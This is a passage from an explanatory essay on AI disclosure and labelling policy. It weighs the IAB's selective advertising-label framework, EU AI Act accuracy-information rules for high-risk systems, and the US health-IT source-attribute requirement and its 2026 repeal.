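Disclosure can also make someone answerable for what AI produces. Publishers that use the EU's editorial exception should publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible for the text. AI agents that book, negotiate or buy on someone's behalf should disclose whom they are acting for. Chinese services may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but they must keep a record for at least six months. Someone harmed by a false article then has someone to pursue, whether or not readers believed it.

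These aims can conflict with calibration. A reader's right to know is a reason to label every use of AI, including harmless ones, but each label on accurate content makes labels less useful for finding inaccurate content.

### The advertising industry's case for fewer labels

On 18 August 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association for digital advertising, published the second version of its voluntary framework on AI disclosure. PPC Land reports that the framework recommends labels only where AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or made by people. Under the framework, a shop that generates pictures of furniture instead of photographing it should label the pictures, but a supplement company that places a photograph of its real product in an AI-generated kitchen doesn't have to.

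The IAB relies heavily on a study by Anindya Ghose of New York University and colleagues, in which telling people that an advertisement was made with generative AI reduced its click-through rate by 31.5%. The IAB argues that this loss of clicks is justified only where AI could mislead people.

HackerNoon reports that the drop in clicks was relative to advertisements by human experts. If so, the label itself may have reduced clicks by more than the reported drop, because NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that fully AI-generated advertisements drew up to 19% more clicks than the experts' did.

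Clicks measure interest, and this figure doesn't show whether people avoided misleading advertisements more than honest ones. It is therefore good evidence that disclosure is expensive for advertisers, but weak evidence about whether it protects consumers. Some people may also avoid even accurate AI-made advertisements because they would rather support human artists. A label lets them act on that preference, so they aren't necessarily making a mistake by not clicking.

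The IAB is right that a selective label can be more useful than a universal one. If only potentially misleading advertisements carried the label, it would give consumers a reason to look more closely at them, much as the "False" label did for headlines. Caroline Giegerich, who led the IAB's working group, argues that labelling everything would teach consumers to ignore labels, which fits what researchers expect of fixed warnings.

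But under this framework the advertiser decides whether its own advertisement could mislead, and by the IAB's figure it stands to lose almost a third of its clicks if it decides the advertisement could. The IAB represents an industry that profits from those clicks, and Giegerich openly named harm to advertisers as one of the risks of too much disclosure. The framework mentions the implied truth effect as a problem with labelling, but misleading advertisements that go unlabelled could benefit from that effect, which is also a reason not to let the advertiser choose.

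The IAB framework also requires less disclosure than EU law in some cases. If an advertiser has permission to clone a living celebrity's voice for an ordinary endorsement, the framework requires no label, but Article 50(4) does if the result would seem authentic. The IAB tells advertisers to follow the stricter rule where one applies.

### Rules that require information about accuracy

Articles 13 and 15 of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and the known circumstances that could lower it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. These requirements were to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk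 systems and later still for AI built into regulated products.

The instructions combine an accuracy record with notices of known weaknesses, and both kinds of information have helped people in some experiments. Accuracy figures helped participants in the study by Erlei and colleagues choose better systems, and notes about an AI's weak points helped participants in the study by Cabrera and colleagues correct more of its mistakes. A bank could use the accuracy figures to compare two credit-scoring systems before buying one, provided both companies measured accuracy the same way.

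The instructions are less likely to help the bank's loan officers with individual decisions. Cabrera and colleagues put each note beside the items it concerned, but a loan officer with a manual has to remember that the system is weak on, say, self-employed applicants, and then notice when she is assessing one. The bank could display a warning on her screen in those cases, which would be closer to what the experiment tested.

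Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, as the European Commission notes, but this notice doesn't have to include the accuracy figures. The applicant therefore receives something close to a bare label, while the bank has figures that might help her decide whether to challenge the result.

The United States introduced a more detailed rule for health care. From January 2025, makers of certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to supply 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, how its makers validated it and how well it performed. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians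 used certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The people who saw an alert did not necessarily see these facts. The rule, in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), required access for "a limited set of identified users". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the software could display the information directly or put it behind a link. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert is unlikely to open a link and read 31 entries, which would be the same for every patient. In the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, detailed information about a model led people to follow both its right and its wrong recommendations more often.

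The rule was probably more useful to hospitals deciding which tools to adopt or switch off. For some attributes, the software also had to show when no information was available. A hospital could treat that gap as a reason for caution, which it could not do if the vendor left the subject out of its brochure.

On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which issued the original rule, finalised a new one that drops the requirement. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that lighter certification will give developers more time for what doctors and hospitals need, and will increase competition. The change takes effect on 27 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027.

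*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects savings of $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, which also removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it is much higher than what the AI information alone could have cost.

The experiments give little reason to think that doctors will judge individual alerts less well without the source attributes. The greater risk is that hospitals will choose worse tools, as people without accuracy figures did in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues. Hospitals can still demand in their contracts that vendors provide the same information, but a small clinic may have little power to get it, and the vendors with the worst results have the most reason to refuse.
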